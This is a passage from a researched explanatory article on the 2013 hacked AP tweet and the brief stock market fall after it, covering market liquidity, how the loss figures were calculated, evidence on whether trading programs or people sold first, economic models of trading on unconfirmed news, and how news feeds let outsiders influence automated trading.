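Even so, it became harder to trade without moving the price. The gap between buying and selling prices in the Toronto fund had nearly always been one cent, the smallest possible, but after the tweet it was sometimes wider. Traders in bond futures also saw the gap widen sharply. Paul Sacks, who traded gold, told Reuters that he withdrew all his offers to buy and sell when the price began to move oddly, because he wanted to know why. Eric Hunsader, the head of the market data firm Nanex, estimated that 20% of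 the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. He told Gandel that it disappeared faster than in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US shares lost $862 billion in value and regained most of it in under half an hour.

High trading volume and poor liquidity can occur together. Sellers were using up the buy orders in the order book while the people and programs that would normally have placed new ones waited.

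### Why no circuit breaker fired

The fall was too small to trigger a trading halt. According to Wang and colleagues, the exchanges paused trading in most shares for five minutes after a drop of 10% within five minutes, but shares such as Apple and Exxon Mobil lost about 1%. A separate rule for the whole market compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close, and the index stayed slightly above that close even at its lowest point that day.

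Exchanges were also introducing a system that blocked trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, another defence against moves much larger than 1%. Baldauf and Mollner found the modest size of the fall useful for their research, because a larger one would probably have triggered the exchange's circuit breakers or the trading programs' own safety limits, and the programs would no longer have been behaving normally.

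### Where the $136 billion came from

News reports widely repeated that the tweet had "erased" or "wiped out" $136 billion. The calculation multiplies the percentage fall in an index by the total value of the companies in it:

0.93% × $14.6 trillion = $135.8 billion

The International Business Times puts the loss at $136.5 billion and credits the calculation to Reuters. The figure presumably differs because Reuters used a less rounded percentage. A fall from 1,578 to the S&P 500's low of 1,563.03 is 0.95%, or about $139 billion, close to the $140 billion in Reuters' longer report. D'Errico and colleagues estimate the loss at $130 billion.

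The total also depends on which companies are included. The *New York Post* reported only $42 billion, according to iMediaEthics. That is about 1% of $4.2 trillion, so the newspaper probably counted just the 30 companies in the Dow. Wang and colleagues valued the entire US share market at $18 trillion, and 1% of that is $180 billion. By the same method, a loss of $121 billion corresponds to a fall of 0.83% in the S&P 500, and $200 billion to a fall of 1.1% across the whole market. The Reformed Broker's "half a trillion dollars" would need a fall of nearly 3%, which didn't happen.

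These figures apply the latest price to every share in existence, although the owners of most shares did nothing during those minutes. They don't measure money that anyone handed over. Someone who held an S&P 500 fund and didn't trade between 1:00 and 1:30 lost nothing.

Before fees, the money some traders lost went to other traders. For example, a trader who sold ten E-mini contracts at 1,565 and bought them back at 1,577 would have lost $6,000 (12 points × $50 × 10), and the traders on the other side would have gained the same amount.

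The volume of trading gives a rough upper limit on these transfers in the E-mini. At the lowest point, a seller received about 15 points less than the price before the tweet, or $750 a contract. If all 620,000 contracts had traded at that price, sellers would have lost about $465 million to buyers, around a third of 1% of the headline figure of $136 billion. The real amount must have been smaller, because most trades took place at higher prices. This estimate leaves out shares, other futures and any trading before 1:09.

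### Who lost and who gained

People with stop-loss orders were among the clearest losers. Someone with a stop half a percent below the market would have sold automatically near the bottom and had to pay more to buy the shares back minutes later. Traders told Wang and colleagues that these orders may also have deepened the fall. Barry Schwartz, a fund manager in Toronto, concluded "never do stop-losses". The Reformed Broker reported hearing that the exchanges would let the sales stand.

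Rick Fier, the head of share trading at Conifer Securities, bought during the fall without selling, and argued that exchanges should not cancel the trades. His profit depended on those trades standing, but cancelling them would also have penalised the buyers who stopped the fall.

The slower market makers were at a disadvantage too, because they took longer to cancel offers to buy at the old, higher prices. Baldauf and Mollner ranked the brokerage firms on the Toronto exchange by how quickly their clients had responded to price changes that morning, then compared how faster and slower firms fared after the tweet. They looked only at trades in which a firm's offer had been waiting in the order book.

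Until 1:08:10, a faster firm took part in 11.55 fewer lots per second than a slower one, where a lot is usually 100 shares. These early trades were bad for whoever had the waiting offer. From then until 1:10:00, the faster firm took part in 46.29 more lots per second, at updated, more profitable prices. Its overall advantage was 0.79 Canadian dollars per second, or about C$110 over the 140 seconds in the study. This sum is tiny, but similar to what an average market maker earned from such trades.

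These results don't necessarily show which firms ended up gaining or losing money. Baldauf and Mollner wanted to know how firms respond to real news, so they valued everyone's shares at 1:10:00, before the market learned that the tweet was false. A slow firm that had bought too early showed a loss at that moment, but it recovered the money if it held the shares for another three minutes.

Large investors may have lost small amounts without noticing, which Hunsader described as "a lot of paper cuts". Mutual funds buy and sell throughout the day, and he thought faster traders had taken advantage of them during the fall.

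The New York Times reported that the CFTC was examining trading in 28 futures contracts during the five minutes before and after the hack, looking for unusual trades and for investors who had deliberately profited. A hacker who sold index futures at 1:07 and bought them back at 1:10 could have made a large profit. The indictment, however, does not allege that the hackers placed any trades. It gives the SEA's motives as spreading propaganda for Assad's government and retaliating against its critics.

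## Who sold first, machines or people

Traders blamed computers within hours of the AP tweet crash and were still blaming them a week later, according to Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says*. Some meant that a program had read the tweet and started the selling. Others meant only that programs had made the fall faster and deeper after someone started it. Good evidence shows that programs deepened the fall. The evidence about who started it is thinner, and on balance it counts against the claim that a program did so by selling the moment it read the tweet.

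### The case for a keyword program

The firmest statement of the view that machines sold first appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* two weeks after the crash. Rogow reported as fact that a program searching for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House" had set off the selling. He suggested that the program might have belonged to a small firm, because the technique was almost a decade old. Such a firm would have needed only enough orders to set off momentum programs, which sell because the price is already falling. But Rogow also wrote that regulators had failed to identify the firm. The programmers and traders he quoted explained how a program could have started the selling, but did not claim to have seen it happen.

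His better evidence is indirect. The more demanding programs he described found no confirmation of the tweet and shut themselves off. So programs with access to Twitter were running that afternoon, and a few others probably had weaker checks. A keyword program could plausibly have sold first, but this evidence doesn't prove that one did.

The traders who spoke to Wang and colleagues on the day were mostly guessing. Jonathan Corpina thought headline-reading programs may have started the selling. Barry Schwartz said he didn't know how markets could react so quickly, so it "must be programmed computer trading". But the S&P 500 took about two minutes to reach its low, and a person can sell an index future in a few seconds. Rick Fier said that "no human believed the story", which can't be right, because traders on the floor of the Chicago exchange were selling S&P futures.

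Many keyword programs would also have missed the report, because AP's own wire never carried it and a program that followed only paid newswires would not have seen it unless its feed included tweets. A week later, Larry Tabb, founder of the research firm Tabb Group, told a CFTC advisory committee that paid feeds arrive in a fixed structure and come with years of history for testing, while a program reading Twitter has to work out who is writing, in what tone and in what context, according to the transcript, *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013). He thought few firms were trading on Twitter yet, and that the same report on the Dow Jones feed would have caused a "much more severe reaction".

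### Fifteen seconds

Eric Hunsader of Nanex supplied the main evidence that people sold first. He told Gandel that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, although most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds. He concluded that people had made the first trades and that programs had followed. His conclusion is more believable because he was a critic of the programs. He compared them to lemmings and told The Fiscal Times that he hoped the crash would wake up regulators.

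If Hunsader is right, people sold within 15 seconds of the tweet, which is fast but possible. The 12-word tweet takes three or four seconds to read, and it appeared on traders' Bloomberg terminals. Floor trader Andrew Frankel described a quick move of "nine, 10, 11 seconds" to The New York Times, after which everyone wanted to know why, though he didn't say when he had started counting. Rich Brown of Thomson Reuters told the newspaper that hundreds of thousands of financial professionals would have seen the report, and that he had no doubt people as well as robots were reacting. His company sold news feeds for trading programs, so he had a commercial reason to put some of the blame on people, but he also conceded that electronic trading had made the problem worse.

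The 15-second figure has weaknesses. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the May 2010 crash by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, points out that the CME doesn't publish the identities of buyers and sellers. Hunsader must therefore have recognised high-frequency firms by the pattern of their orders. If a small firm's keyword program had sold 50 contracts in the first second, that sale could have looked like anyone else's.

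The exchange's clock and Twitter's may also not have matched, so Baldauf and Mollner started measuring the market's reaction ten seconds before the tweet. If Hunsader's comparison had an error of that size, the 15-second gap he found could have been anywhere from 5 to 25 seconds. But even 5 seconds is very slow for a program that trades within milliseconds of reading a word.

A program could also take 15 seconds to sell if it waited for enough people to repeat a report. Rogow mentioned that some programs checked for clusters of tweets before acting. ABC News' count of retweets averages 4.4 a second, so a program that required 50 retweets would have sold after about 11 seconds. At the much faster rate that D'Errico and colleagues reported, it would have sold in less than one second. These figures are rough because retweets don't arrive at a steady rate, but the 11-second figure is close to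 Hunsader's.

### Dataminr's two alerts

Some firms relied on a specialist company to read Twitter for them, which could have added another delay. Dataminr, whose software detects bursts of tweets, sent two alerts that afternoon.

The first alert went out after the software picked up terms such as "explosion" and "White House". Its recipients included hedge funds and government agencies, and the trading firms' own programs were then ready to sell, according to The Week's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Because the software looks for bursts of posts, it may have waited several seconds for retweets before sending the alert. The client's program then had to receive it, apply its own rules and send an order, so the whole process could plausibly have taken 15 seconds.

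The Week says the whole process took the blink of an eye, which doesn't fit Hunsader's timing. It gives no time for the alert and doesn't name any client whose program sold. People could read the alerts too, so even an exact time would not show whether a person or a program had acted on one.

Dataminr's second alert warned that hackers had probably taken over the account. It went out at 1:11 p.m., "just four minutes" after the false tweet, its chief executive Ted Bailey told Carrier Management (2013). The alert cited a tweet from Evan McMorris-Santoro, a reporter in the White House basement, who posted at 1:10:06, when the market was already at or near its low. The recovery had therefore started before Dataminr's clients received the warning.

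The company told Fortune that it had alerted clients to the hoax two minutes before major news outlets did. This may well be true, since AP's press office took several minutes longer, but the market had moved faster than the newsrooms. A client that sold on the first alert and waited for the hoax alert before buying back would have been buying as prices rose.

### From one sale to a 1% fall

The heaviest selling seems to have come some time after the first reaction. In *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, a blog post based on his own trading charts, Eric Brown (2013) put the start of the selloff two minutes after the tweet. That can't be exactly right, because prices had almost reached their low by then. But the tweet went out at 1:07:50, so if Brown counted in whole minutes from 1:07, the actual gap could have been as short as 70 seconds. Keith Fishe, who sat on the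 CFTC's subcommittee on high-frequency trading, also saw "a pretty good lag" between the tweet and the trade that moved the market. He gave no figure, but thought the lag was too long for a program that reads a message and trades on it.

A fast program might then have sold almost immediately with little effect, while the selling that moved the market began later. The example below, which uses invented order sizes and program rules, shows how a modest sale can grow. Suppose the E-mini is trading at 1,573. Its price moves in steps of a quarter of a point, and buyers have placed orders for 500 contracts at each step below that.

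Suppose someone sells 2,000 contracts when there are offers to buy 500 at each price step. The sale uses up the offers at four steps, and the price falls one point, or 0.06%. If market makers had cancelled three-quarters of those offers just beforehand, leaving 125 contracts at each step, the same sale would use up 16 steps and the price would fall four points, or 0.25%.

| Who sells | Contracts | Total fall with all buyers present | Total fall after market makers withdraw |
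|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | 2,000 | 1 point | 4 points |
| Momentum program that sells after a 0.2% fall | 1,000 | Does not sell | 6 points |
| Holders with stop-loss orders 0.3% below the starting price | 1,000 | Do not sell | 8 points |

The first sale is the same size in both cases, but the final fall is eight times larger when the market makers withdraw. The calculation is the same whether a person or a program sent the first order, so evidence that machines amplified the fall does not indicate that a machine started it.

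#### How well the evidence supports each step

The evidence is strongest that trading programs withdrew their offers. Dennis Dick, a trader in Las Vegas, told Carrier Management that high-frequency traders cancel their orders "on even one little tweet". Baldauf and Mollner also found that the faster market makers in Toronto avoided early trades, even in shares whose prices ended up unchanged. The economists suspect that the fast programs couldn't yet tell which shares the news would affect and cancelled their offers in case the price moved.

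Toronto also has designated market makers, firms with a formal duty to keep trading in certain shares orderly. Baldauf and Mollner found no sign that these firms behaved differently from other firms of similar speed.

The first machine to react may have cancelled offers to buy instead of selling. Somebody looking only at trades would then see a person selling first, even though programs had already withdrawn some buy offers.

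Carrier Management also reported that stop-loss orders added to the selling, but nobody seems to have published how many were triggered, so their share of the selling is unknown.

Hunsader thought that momentum programs might have processed the bad news without selling on it, and that this made them quicker to sell once prices began to fall. In the example above, a program might lower its trigger from 0.2% to 0.1% after a very negative headline. The false tweet would then have changed the program's behavior, even though the program's log would record a price move as the reason for the sale. Classifying each program as trading on either news or prices would miss this effect.

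Bryan Durkin of CME Group, the exchange where the E-mini trades, told the CFTC's committee that there was "a great deal of liquidity" as the contract fell from 1,573 to 1,557 and recovered within five minutes. He said the move was rapid but orderly, with trades occurring step by step and no gaps. The 16-point fall covered 64 price steps, so buyers were still present all the way down. There may have been fewer of them at each step, which would explain why traders complained that liquidity had vanished. But Durkin's description makes it harder to accept Hunsader's claim that trading capacity disappeared faster than in 2010, when buyers in the E-mini almost ran out.

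#### Would people alone have done the same?

Eric Brown argued that news of an explosion that injured the president ought to move the market, and that human traders shouting orders in a pit would also have sold, only more slowly. He gave the example of President Kennedy's assassination, after which the Dow fell 3% on the day and recovered within a week. Michael Gorham, who had spent 18 years at the CME, told the committee that it wasn't uncommon for false rumours that the president had been assassinated to circulate a couple of times a year, and that he knew of no case in which anyone had tracked down the source.

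Brown is probably right that people would have wanted to sell. But only 132 seconds passed between the false tweet and the first clear denial, and in a slower market some of them would have heard the denial before they could sell. The speed of trading may not change how a true report affects prices by the end of the day, but it matters a lot for a false report that people believe for only two minutes.

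### The flash crash of 2010

Investigators established much more about the flash crash of 6 May 2010 because the CFTC had the records. Kirilenko and colleagues used data on every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, with an identifier for each buyer's and seller's account.

According to the official report, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. It therefore sold faster when other traders became more active, even if they were active because the price was collapsing.

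The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The CME's system paused trading for five seconds, and the price steadied soon after trading resumed.

| | 6 May 2010 | 23 April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| What began the fall | A mutual fund company's program selling E-mini contracts | A false tweet; first seller unknown |
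| Time from the start to the low | About 13 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Size of the fall | 4.7% in three minutes, for the main S&P 500 fund | About 1% |
| Trading pause in the E-mini | 5 seconds | None |

The fund company had the largest change in position of any E-mini trader that year, and the high-frequency firms could not absorb it. Some accounts bought and sold all day without building up large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues divided these into High Frequency Traders and slower Market Makers, which together never held more than 6,000 contracts.

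The High Frequency Traders traded the same way during the crash as on ordinary days, tending to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell as it fell. The slower Market Makers usually bought as the price fell, which cushions the drop, but they changed this pattern during the crash.

If fast firms also followed their usual rules in 2013, the AP tweet crash could have happened without any program reading the tweet. A wave of sales by frightened people would have been enough to start the fall, and the firms' programs could have deepened it by trading as normal. The comparison with 2010 is limited, because the seller then wanted to get rid of 75,000 contracts, while the sellers in 2013 mostly wanted to buy back as soon as they learned the truth.

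The flash crash also shows how hard it can be to label a seller as a machine or a person. People at the fund company decided to sell, and a program set the pace. In 2013, someone who read the tweet could have used an execution program to sell, and the resulting orders would have looked automated.

### The CFTC's inquiry and its committee

Two days after the AP tweet crash, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton confirmed the agency's inquiry into 28 futures contracts and called it "standard operating procedure" in an interview for The Hill's *Markets watchdog*. The agency was looking for misconduct, so it wouldn't necessarily have identified the first seller. A firm whose program sold in good faith on a false headline had probably broken no rule. The CFTC does not appear to have published a result, though it published a joint report with the SEC within five months of the 2010 flash crash.

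On 30 April the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee discussed the crash in the last session of a day spent mostly on data reporting. Its chairman, Commissioner Scott O'Malia, had added the session because he wanted to hear from the exchanges before deciding on a response (O'Malia 2013, *Opening Statement*). Chilton told the meeting that high-frequency traders had likely made money both on the way down and on the way up (Chilton 2013, *Meltdown Moments*), but he offered no trading records to support this.

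Fishe doubted that any program had traded directly on the tweet. He argued that a misplaced comma can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and that reading text is so error-prone that few firms would bet money on it. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, asked whether programs traded on keywords from the Dow Jones feed, and Tabb told him that they did.

O'Malia had already said that the market moved slowly by the standards of automated trading, and asked whether a different set of participants had been active. He added that Durkin would probably want to stay away from the question. The CME held records that could have answered it, but Durkin did not respond, and Tabb talked about Twitter instead.

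Several members thought other questions mattered more than who had sold. Chuck Vice of ICE, another exchange company, said that trying to imagine every way bad data could reach a market was "tilting at windmills", and that exchanges should protect themselves against sudden moves whatever the cause. Evelyn Fuhrer thought the market had been lucky that the false report came from one source and nobody corroborated it. She expected a different result if hackers had posted the same story on several news accounts at once. Many of the committee members worked for exchanges and trading firms, so they had reason to avoid blaming automated trading. None of them presented data about who had sold.

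### Records that would settle the matter

Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, argue that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to say what caused what. They studied commentary about the crash instead, and concluded that social media now connect human conversation to automated systems in contagious and volatile ways. The commentary is good evidence of how people explained the crash, but many of them were guessing.

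Karppi and Crawford are right about what an outsider can know, but a regulator can find out more. If the exchange recorded the time of every order, an investigator can identify the account that sold first, however fast the trading was and without seeing the firm's code. The code matters only for explaining why the account sold.

An investigator could start with records like those used in the flash crash study. They show the account on each side of every trade, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second, with a sequence number to order trades within the same second. The investigator would also need the orders that traders cancelled before they were filled, to see whether market makers withdrew before the first large sale. The exchange's clock would have to match Twitter's to within a fraction of a second.

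The investigator would then have to find out who was behind each account. This was hard in 2013 because the CFTC was still working on a rule to collect that information. In *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler before the Technology Advisory Committee* (2013), Gensler urged the commission to finish the rule "so that we can know the actual owners and controllers of futures accounts". A label showing whether each order was manual or automatic would also help. CFTC staff later separated the two in futures data going back to January 2013, so the April records probably include such a label.

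Account records do not always settle disputes. Even after the investigation of the flash crash, Nanex maintained that the fund company's program had never sent orders designed to trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's orders and found that half were market orders, which are designed to trade immediately.

It is not known what the first sellers in 2013 had read. A trading firm's logs might show the input that came just before an order, and Dataminr's logs would show when it sent its first alert and to whom. Even without those logs, an automated sale at 1:07:51 would be strong evidence of a keyword program. An automated sale at 1:08:05 could have followed a retweet count, a Dataminr alert or a price fall caused by human sellers, and the logs would be needed to determine which.

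## Why it pays to trade on news before checking it

The first traders to sell on the false AP tweet may have made a reasonable bet. Checking a report takes time, and other traders can move the price in the meantime. Firms therefore have a reason to let programs trade on unconfirmed news, even though they know some of it will be false.

### Acting or waiting

In an example with invented numbers, a trader who sells as soon as bad news appears gains 60 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the amount traded) if the news is true, because the price keeps falling after the sale. If the news is false, the price recovers and the trader loses 40 buying back. A trader who waits for confirmation avoids that loss but gains only 5 on true news, since most of the fall is over by then.

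If p is the probability that the news is true, the average results are:

acting at once = 60p − 40(1 − p)

waiting = 5p

| Chance that the news is true | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −10.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 59.0 | 4.95 |

Trading on news immediately makes money on average if the news is more than 40% likely to be true, and makes more than waiting to check it if that probability is above about 42%. With a source that is right 99% of the time, a trader in one E-mini contract worth $80,000 would earn $472 on average by trading immediately and about $40 by waiting.

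When the source is this reliable, larger losses on false news hardly affect whether a trader should act before checking. A false report would have to cost the trader more than 54% of the amount traded before it became better to wait for confirmation. In the AP tweet crash, someone who sold at the bottom and bought back after the recovery lost about 1%.

Extraordinary claims are less likely to be true, and in the earlier example, AP's report of an attack on the president was only 50% likely to be true. A program that used those odds might still have sold. Suppose selling on a true report gains 3%, as much as the Dow fell after President Kennedy's assassination, and selling on a false one loses 1%. Selling is then profitable on average whenever the report is more than 25% likely to be true.

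A trader with no rivals would do better to check the news before trading. Nobody else would move the price in the meantime, so the trader would earn the full 60 on true news and nothing on false news. With a 99% reliable source, that averages 59.4, slightly more than trading at once. Waiting earns only 5 in the example because other traders have already sold, and each firm that speeds up makes checking less profitable for the rest.

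The calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses. Investors with stop-loss orders lost money because other people sold on the tweet, but the first seller didn't have to pay for those losses.

### Fast and slow traders in the same market

Dugast and Foucault (2014), in *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals*, built a model in which the profit from acting or waiting depends on how many traders choose each. They open with the AP tweet crash but put the Dow's fall at 145 basis points, apparently confusing basis points with index points.

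The model has one asset, which will be worth either 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its price starts at 0.5. Speculators can buy a signal about which value it will be. The signal has reliability θ, meaning that with probability θ it reveals the true value, and otherwise it is no better than a coin toss.

1. Before any news arrives, each speculator decides whether to buy the signal. Those who buy it can also pay an extra cost, Δ, to trade fast. In practice this could be the fee for placing a computer next to the exchange's own machines.
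2. The signal arrives, and the fast speculators trade on it without knowing whether it is real. Other people are buying and selling for unrelated reasons. A market maker who hasn't seen the signal sets the price from the total of all orders.
3. The speculators finish checking. Everyone who bought the signal now knows whether it was real and can trade. If it was real, they trade in the direction of the signal. If it was false and the price has moved, they trade the other way and push the price back.
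4. The asset pays 1 or 0.

Slow speculators trade only at step 3, so they never trade on a false signal.

Let α be the number of fast speculators as a fraction of the most that unrelated traders might buy or sell. When α is small, the speculators' orders are easy to hide among everyone else's. As α grows, the market maker is more likely to work out what the speculators know and adjust the price before they can profit. The average profit from trading at step 2 is:

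profit from speed = (θ/2)(1 − α)

Speculators keep paying for speed until this profit has fallen to Δ. As long as some speculators remain slow, that gives:

α = 1 − 2Δ/θ

If speed costs more than θ/2, nobody buys it and false news never moves the price. Otherwise, α is also the probability that the fast speculators' orders move the price at step 2, and when they do, they move it by θ/2. The chance that a signal moves the price and then turns out to be false is (1 − θ)α.

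The table applies these formulas with a cost Δ of 0.08, or 0.04 in the last column. It assumes the signal itself is cheap enough that some speculators stay slow.

| Reliability (θ) | Chance that a false signal moves the price | Size of the move | Chance that a signal ends in a price reversal | The same, if speed costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.10 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 | 36% | 48% |
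| 0.90 | 82% | 0.45 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 0.495 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Price reversals are most common when the source is of middling quality. They are rare when it is very poor, because few speculators trade on it quickly, and when it is very good, because it is seldom wrong.

But a false report from a very reliable source, as AP was, is the most likely to move the price and moves it furthest. In another version of the model, where reliability varies from one news item to the next, Dugast and Foucault found that very large, quick reversals were most frequent for assets whose news was about 90% reliable on average.

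#### Accurate prices and sudden reversals

In this model, making fast trading cheaper always makes reversals more likely, but it doesn't make prices less accurate on average. The early price becomes more accurate because signals contain some real information and more people trade on them. The later price is at least as accurate as before because the market maker learns the direction of the signal from the first round of orders and whether it was real from the second, which is easier than working out both at once. Academic studies could therefore be right that high-frequency traders helped prices reflect new information, even if traders were also right to complain of ever more sudden crashes.

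Dugast and Foucault heavily revised their 2014 paper as *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2017), published in a journal in 2018, and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In the 2014 model, one fee covered both the signal and the later check. In the revised model, companies sell a raw signal and a checked signal separately, and each costs a fixed amount to produce. If the raw signal becomes cheaper, more people trade on it, and the price already reflects much of the news by the time the checked signal arrives. The checked signal is then usually worth less, so fewer traders buy it, and its seller has to charge each of them more.

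When the raw signal contains real information more than about 29% of the time, a cheaper raw signal always reduces demand for the checked one. In one example, where the raw signal contains real information 75% of the time, demand for the checked signal shrinks as the raw signal gets cheaper, then drops to zero once the two cost about the same to produce. Prices are then more accurate in the first minutes after the news and less accurate later. Traders go without the check because nobody sells it, since too few customers would pay for it, and not simply because they are in a hurry.

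*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) has a related result from a model in which fund managers search large datasets for patterns that predict returns. More data make the best patterns more precise, but can also lead managers to search less hard for precise ones. The model is about choosing investment strategies, so it doesn't bear directly on breaking news.

#### What the models leave out

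The two economists proposed ways to test these theories but did not run the tests. Their model assumes that the market maker always stays and sets a price, but the best evidence from the AP tweet crash is that market makers' programs cancelled their offers. A model that allowed this would presumably produce deeper price falls.

False signals also occur at random in the model, whereas a hacker chooses which account to attack and what to write. In the table, a false report moves prices most when it comes from the most reliable source, so a hacker who wants to move prices would probably attack that source's account.

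The model helps explain why regulators may struggle to judge what traders did. After false bad news, fast speculators sell, the price falls, and they buy back once they have checked the news. Dugast and Foucault point out that an outsider could mistake this sequence for "momentum ignition", in which a trader deliberately starts a price move to profit from it. The CFTC was looking for deliberate profit in the trading of April 2013. A firm that sold on the tweet in good faith and bought back after the denial could have left the same trading record as one that had known the tweet was false.

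### People who never saw the report

In these models, the speculators all read the news themselves. D'Errico and colleagues, also prompted by the AP tweet crash, doubted that a single tweet could explain it and studied how traders copy one another. In their model, the price depends on the average of all traders' opinions of the asset's value. At each step, every trader forms a new opinion by averaging the opinions of traders they trust, and the amount of trust changes over time. Some traders are leaders, whom others follow but who ignore everyone outside their own group.

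A simplified example with invented numbers shows what copying adds. Suppose 100 traders all think an index is worth 100, and the price is their average opinion. Ten of them are leaders. At each step, the other 90 average their own previous opinion with the leaders' previous opinion, and the weight they give the leaders never changes. The leaders read a false report, lower their estimate to 98 for one step, and then learn the truth.

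| Step | Leaders' opinion | Followers' opinion | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1. Leaders believe it | 98 | 100 | 99.8 |
| 2. Leaders learn that it is false | 100 | 99 | 99.1 |
| 3. | 100 | 99.5 | 99.55 |
| 4. | 100 | 99.75 | 99.78 |

The price is lowest after the leaders have corrected their mistake, because the followers are still copying the leaders' view from one step earlier. Most of the fall comes from these followers, who may never have seen the report.

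D'Errico and colleagues simulated 100 traders and suddenly changed the opinions of some of them. Prices fell more when leaders changed their minds than when followers did. In one run, chosen to resemble the Dow on 23 April, a change of opinion among ten leaders caused a sharp fall and a recovery.

The price returned to its old level in that run because the model assumed that traders trusted people whose opinions were close to a fixed estimate of the asset's true value. When traders instead trusted people whose opinions were close to their own, the price often stayed low. The simulations do not include trading programs, and D'Errico and colleagues left fitting the model to real data for later work. In 2013 the market began to recover at almost the same moment as the first clear denial, so if copying did deepen the fall, followers must have copied leaders quickly.

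### Evidence from a news vendor's mistakes

The effect of news-reading programs on prices is hard to measure because the news itself also moves prices. von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, separated the two effects using errors by RavenPack, a company that scores articles on the Dow Jones newswire. RavenPack delivers its scores about 0.3 seconds after an article appears. They include the article's sentiment and its relevance, from 0 to 100, to each company it mentions. A bank that only advises on a takeover typically scores about 20 for relevance. RavenPack recommended that customers use only articles with relevance scores of 90 or more, and the economists found that prices didn't react to the rest.

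RavenPack started selling the scores in April 2009. It released better software in 2011 and 2012 and rescored old articles with each new version, so the economists could compare the score traders had received with a more accurate one that nobody had at the time. An error in the original score changed what the programs received without changing the news.

In a study of articles from April 2009 to September 2012, some had received a high relevance score by mistake. Share prices moved on these articles in the direction of the sentiment score, then corrected after 30 seconds. Since the articles barely concerned the companies, the most likely explanation is that programs had traded on the scores.

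Other articles were important, but the old software had scored only some of them correctly. For those, the share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher than for the ones it missed, a 10% increase relative to the average share of about 13%. Trading volume also came sooner.

Liquidity got worse in those five seconds. Prices moved further for each dollar traded, and buying and selling cost more. One explanation is that traders without the scores pulled back because they feared trading with somebody who had them.

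Important articles that the old software missed might have differed from the others in some way unrelated to RavenPack. To check, the economists used scores for articles going back to February 2004, five years before any customer could buy them. In that period prices reacted the same way to both kinds of article. The difference in reactions appeared when RavenPack went on sale, which is good evidence that the scores caused it.

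The published version, *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020), describes the price distortions as small. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, quotes the economists' view that the market is "quite resilient" to inaccurate scores. The scores had their greatest effect on press releases, and the economists say the software is particularly good at discounting the positive spin in them.

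The 30-second correction is probably a poor guide to how long a false report can do damage. RavenPack's errors concerned how much a real article mattered to a company, and anyone who opened the article could see the mistake. On 23 April 2013 the text was false, so reading it more carefully could raise suspicion but couldn't show whether it was true. The first clear denial came 132 seconds after the tweet. The study also covers only one vendor, and its sample ends seven months before the AP tweet crash. Von Beschwitz and colleagues think the total effect of news-reading software is much larger, because other companies sell similar scores and some trading firms produce their own.

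#### Learning whom to trust

The same study found that traders relied more on RavenPack in industries where its sentiment scores had recently predicted prices well. When this past accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the scores' effect on returns in the first five seconds almost doubled. The economists couldn't tell whether the trading programs adjusted themselves or people updated them.

This kind of learning protects a firm against a source that is often wrong, but does little against one serious false report from a good source. Suppose a firm checked AP's last 10,000 posts and found that one was false. With the numbers used at the start of this section, trading immediately on AP's next post would still earn 59.99 basis points on average, so the firm would have no reason to change its program. A rule requiring corroboration would have cost it money on the other 9,999 posts.

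Public exposure can have a stronger effect on readers. *Fake News*, a study of false articles about companies, found that after an SEC investigation drew attention to such articles, investors immediately reacted less to everything on the platforms involved, including legitimate news. The change was mostly in small companies with many individual shareholders, so it isn't clear that professional firms trading index futures would respond the same way.

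## How wide inputs connect an order-only program to the world

When a firm adds a news feed to a trading program, the program can still send only the same orders. In the earlier example, the news program and the price program could each trade up to ten E-mini contracts and do nothing else. But the feed changes which events trigger an order, who can cause those events, and how many other programs send the same order at the same time.

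### What an order depends on

An order depends on an event if changing the event, and nothing else, could change the order. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a formal version of this test to analyse what AI systems have an incentive to do. In their terms, a program's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a policy "responds" to a variable if setting the variable to another value could change the decision.

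The news program responds to anything that changes the words in its feed, including events several steps removed from it. If the indictment is right, the orders of any program that followed AP's account on 23 April 2013 depended on whether someone at AP typed a password into a fake login page, which a developer was unlikely to have tested for.

Each yes-or-no condition a program checks doubles the number of situations it can face, so a program that checks 20 conditions can face 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations.

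Adding inputs can make a program easier or harder to fool, depending on how it combines them. Suppose each of ten feeds independently carries a false report of an attack on one day in 1,000. A program that sells when any of the ten reports an attack will sell by mistake on about 1% of days, about ten times as often as a program with one feed. A program that sells only when two particular feeds both report an attack will do so by mistake on one day in a million. But feeds' errors are often not independent. In the United Airlines case, Google News and Bloomberg both presented the same old article as new, so a program that checked one against the other would have found that they agreed.

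### How outsiders can steer the orders

Anyone who can write to an input gains some influence over the orders, even without access to the program. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, named a closely related problem in computer security and described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

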